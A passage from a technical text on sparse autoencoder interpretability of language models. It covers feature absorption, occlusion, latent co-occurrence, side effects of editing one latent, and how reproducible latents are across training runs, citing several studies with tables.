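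The sparsity penalty can cause this because one latent for a recurring combination needs less total activation than two separate ones, as in the earlier three-latent example. The "lion" latent can therefore write both the animal and the initial letter, while the letter latent stays off.

If a latent labeled "words starting with L" does not fire on "lion", its label would be specific but not fully sensitive. Ablating the latent could also mislead, because it would have no effect on "lion" even if the model uses that word's first letter.

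Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens and found that absorption did not consistently fall with more data. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own SAEs for MLP outputs, but they point out that researchers had mostly used the absorption test on the residual stream and that it may miss absorption elsewhere.

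In the 2024 version of their IOI study, Makelov and colleagues found over-splitting, in which an SAE learns many more than two latents for a property with only two values, such as the order of the two names. These latents often have no clear interpretation. A diagram with a node for each latent would make a simple distinction look like many separate ones, and removing one node might have little effect because the others remain.

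The other problem, occlusion, leaves a property with too few latents. At the last position of an IOI prompt, the query of name mover 10.0 contains both the right name and the repeated name. Ablating either changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so both matter about equally. Yet across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, the SAEs learned latents for many individual right names and very few repeated ones.

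Makelov and colleagues noticed that the vectors for right names were slightly longer than those for repeated names. To test whether the length mattered, they subtracted part of the right-name vectors from the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more latents the SAEs learned for repeated names. This is good evidence that the stronger signal had kept the SAEs from learning the weaker one.

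The training loss suggests how a small difference in length could have such a large effect. As an earlier section showed, a latent that works alone falls λ/2 short of the feature's strength m. Subtracting the loss with the latent from the loss without it gives a benefit of

m² − (λm − λ²/4) = (m − λ/2)².

With λ = 1.6, a feature of strength 1.2 gives a benefit of 0.16, and one of strength 1 gives 0.04, so a 20% difference in strength makes a fourfold difference in benefit. When space for latents is limited, the weaker feature can be left without one even if the model depends on it just as much. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent a property.

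### Latents that occur together

Two latents A and B are statistically independent if

P(both active) = P(A active) × P(B active).

If two independent latents are each active on 1% of tokens, they should both be active on 0.01%, or 100 tokens in a million. A count of 5,000 would mean that they tend to occur together, and a count of zero would suggest that they exclude each other. This test considers only whether the latents are active, so their activation strengths could still be related even if the count is near 100.

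Dependence between latents affects how to interpret an ablation. If two latents nearly always occur together, removing one creates an activation that rarely or never occurs on ordinary text. The resulting change in the model's output may partly reflect this unfamiliar combination.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) studied whether latents are independent by building artificial activations from them. If latents were fully independent, any set of them with plausible strengths should add up to something GPT-2 small treats as a normal activation. They call this the "bag of SAE latents" view.

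They used Bloom's SAE for the residual stream entering layer 1 and started from the activation at the last token of each of 1,000 short texts. They moved this activation in small steps towards a target and measured at each step how far the final layer's activation had moved from its original value. This distance typically grows slowly and then jumps. Earlier research had shown that the jump comes sooner if the target is another real activation than if it is a random point.

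The artificial targets used the same activation strengths as the starting point but different latents. One kind used random latents, another used latents that are active about as often as the originals, and a third also roughly preserved the angles between each latent and the strongest one. The table gives the average step at which the final layer changed fastest. In the first version, all steps have the same length, and in the second, each step covers 1% of the distance to the target. The gap is the largest difference between the cumulative distributions for that kind of target and for real targets, so 0 would be a perfect match.

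| Target | Step, equal lengths | Gap | Step, equal shares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 51.7 | 0 |
| Random point | 52.5 | 0.44 | 64.9 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 55.3 | 0.19 |
| Latents of similar frequency | 49.9 | 0.31 | 57.1 | 0.27 |
| Similar frequency and angles | 43.5 | 0.11 | 55.7 | 0.22 |

With equal lengths, preserving the angles makes the artificial activations behave much more like real ones, which Giglemiani and colleagues take as evidence against the bag view. But the distance to the target also varies, and it affects when the jump occurs. With equal shares of that distance, which remove this difference, random latents match the real result more closely than either of the more careful constructions. Most of the benefit of preserving angles may therefore come from distance.

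A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on the final layer. Giglemiani and colleagues moved real and artificial activations towards random points and measured how far each could go before the final layer changed by a fixed amount. Real activations could move furthest. Even artificial activations with frequencies and angles similar to the real ones could move no further than random points, and those matched only on frequency could move less far. SAE reconstruction error explained little of the difference.

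The artificial combinations of latents therefore lack something that real ones have, but the experiment does not identify what. In particular, Giglemiani and colleagues did not control for which latents usually occur together. They also tested only one layer. Counting how often latents activate together on ordinary text would directly test whether they are statistically dependent, and repeating the count on IOI or greater-than prompts would show whether a task creates its own dependencies.

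### Changing one latent without the others

Researchers can always change one number in a list of latent activations, but this may not change only one thing in the model. Raising latent A's activation by δ adds δ times its writing direction, d_A, to the model's activation. If the SAE then encodes the result, latent B's reading changes by

δ × (e_B · d_A),

where e_B is the direction B reads. If the dot product is 0.5, raising A by 4 raises B's reading by 2, which may be enough to activate B. A simple first test is therefore to make the change, encode the activation again and count how many other latents have moved.

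This test measures only interference within the dictionary. Researchers usually care more about whether one meaningful property can change while others stay the same. Makelov and colleagues used edits to test this for the names and their order in IOI. With SAEs trained on web text, they often needed 32 or more changes to produce a noticeable effect.

Leask and colleagues ran a different test on their GPT-2 small dictionaries, using collections of text divided into classes. For each class, they trained a simple classifier on the model's activations. They then scored each latent by

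(average activation on the class − average activation on other text) × (d · P),

where d is the latent's writing direction and P is the classifier's weight vector. A latent that averages 3 on the class and 1 elsewhere, with a dot product of 0.5, scores 1. The researchers removed up to 50 of the highest-scoring latents for a class. If those latents are separate from the rest, that class's classifier should become less accurate while the others are unaffected.

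The latents generally became less effective at isolating one class as dictionaries grew, although the decline was not steady. This could be because broad latents split into narrower ones, and 50 narrow latents cover less of a class than 50 broad ones. If so, narrower latents are not necessarily easier to control, since a researcher may have to change more of them to affect the whole property.

### Whether the same latents return

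If a dictionary recovers the model's own units, a second dictionary trained the same way should recover the same units. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same MLP of Pythia-160M, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 small. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same text in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed.

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once for reading directions and once for writing directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of their latents. With nine SAEs, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30%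 were shared.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One scored well for the description "abbreviated country name" in US Supreme Court citations, but the latent paired with it in the other SAE was unrelated. A single training run can therefore miss features that people would recognise, and a good label does not show that a latent will appear in another run.

The match rates for GPT-2 are higher. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier studies in which more than 90% of latents matched. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents in their GPT-2 small dictionaries had a close match in another SAE of the same size. These dictionaries used a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, whereas those of Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK.

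In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's layer 7 residual stream, each with 16,384 latents, changing only the starting weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose writing direction matched its own with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%.

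| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU dictionaries were by far the most stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. This is reassuring for the case studies, whose main dictionaries used a ReLU and a penalty, but most of those dictionaries were for attention outputs or MLPs, which Gerasimov and colleagues did not test. More training helped TopK SAEs only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

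Unstable latents also mattered less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

The automatic descriptions of stable and unstable latents differed. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable group's descriptions and 32.0% of the stable group's. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy. Latents for fragments of words are therefore less likely to reappear than latents for phrases and their roles in a sentence.

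The unstable latents still had structure. Together, their directions occupied a smaller part of the activation space than those of the stable latents, and this part was similar in every run even though the individual latents did not recur. A set of directions fitted to the unstable latents of one SAE also fitted those of the others well.

Different SAEs can choose different directions in a plane and still describe the same points. For example, the point (1, 1) is the sum of one unit along (1, 0) and one along (0, 1), but it is also 1.41 units along the diagonal. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 80 features with unrestricted directions and 20 confined to one plane. Almost every SAE recovered the 80 features, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

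The circles found by Engels and colleagues are natural candidates for such regions, because a circle can be divided among latents in many ways. Gerasimov and colleagues did not identify what the regions in GPT-2 represent, and they acknowledge that latents could be unstable for other reasons.

Their method also helps with a problem in automatic labelling. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could still get high interpretability scores, as in Heap and colleagues' control. But few of these SAEs' latents reappeared in other runs, so stability could be used to tell the trained model from the random one even though the labels could not.

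### More data and better agreement

To test whether agreement depends on the amount of training data, Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's rule for shared latents. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the total number of active latents for a batch of tokens but lets the number vary from token to token.

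| Training tokens | Shared latents, ReLU | Shared latents, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

SAEs trained on much less data reconstructed activations almost as well as the full-data SAE. A dictionary can therefore score well on loss recovered even if few of its latents would survive further training. Reports on GPT-2 small dictionaries usually give loss recovered but not reproducibility, so they don't show how many latents would survive.

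Ghosh and colleagues may overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three example pairs they show, the matching latents have the same index in both dictionaries. Each dictionary has at least 16,384 latents, so this would be extremely unlikely unless the two runs started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem with Google's published SAEs for Gemma 2, which all started from the same seed, which made latents in neighbouring layers easier to match.

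Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data will make two SAEs agree under four conditions. Both must have the same training objective, the error on their samples must approach the error on all text, and training must find the best solution. There must also be only one best set of directions, apart from the order of the latents. More data reduces sampling error, but it cannot determine which set of directions to use if several describe a plane equally well. The researchers recommend explicitly checking reproducibility whenever individual latents are studied.

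Combining several runs can also produce a more stable dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from their SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable latents. But some latents became less stable during that training, which suggests that directions specific to one run can still improve the reconstruction.

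A latent can also recur in every run without being a new kind of unit. Many of the recurring latents in the Gemma transcoders discussed earlier were close copies of single neurons.

### Whether a useful dictionary has to be unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat an SAE's latents as "a pragmatically useful decomposition", not as a complete list of the features a model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise choosing a dictionary size for each task. Two dictionaries can divide an activation differently while describing the same computation.

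This is a reasonable defence of using SAEs, but it does not justify every conclusion drawn from them. A claim about the activation itself can hold even if the dictionary changes. For example, the IOI signal depends partly on the word "and", and Kissane and colleagues confirmed this by patching activations without an SAE. A claim that three particular latents carry the signal, or that a circuit contains 200 units, depends much more on the dictionary, because splitting alone could change either number while the model stays the same.

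A dictionary must be more than useful to support a claim that something is absent from a model. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and so verify, for instance, that it will never lie. A useful dictionary cannot guarantee this, because it may lack the relevant latent through occlusion, insufficient size or an unlucky initialization.

Researchers also need to choose a test of usefulness in advance. Otherwise, they could try several dictionaries, keep the one that gives the neatest explanation and call it useful for that reason. Repeating the analysis with a second dictionary would be a fairer check. The comparison should cover both the individual latents and the directions that a group of latents spans.

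For the IOI signal, researchers could retrain the layer 5 attention SAE from several starting points and look for counterparts of latents 7515, 27535 and 44256. If these did not reappear, researchers could check whether other latents spanned the same directions and whether removing those directions reduced the logit difference by a similar amount. Finding both would support the account of the signal but show that its division into three latents was specific to one dictionary.
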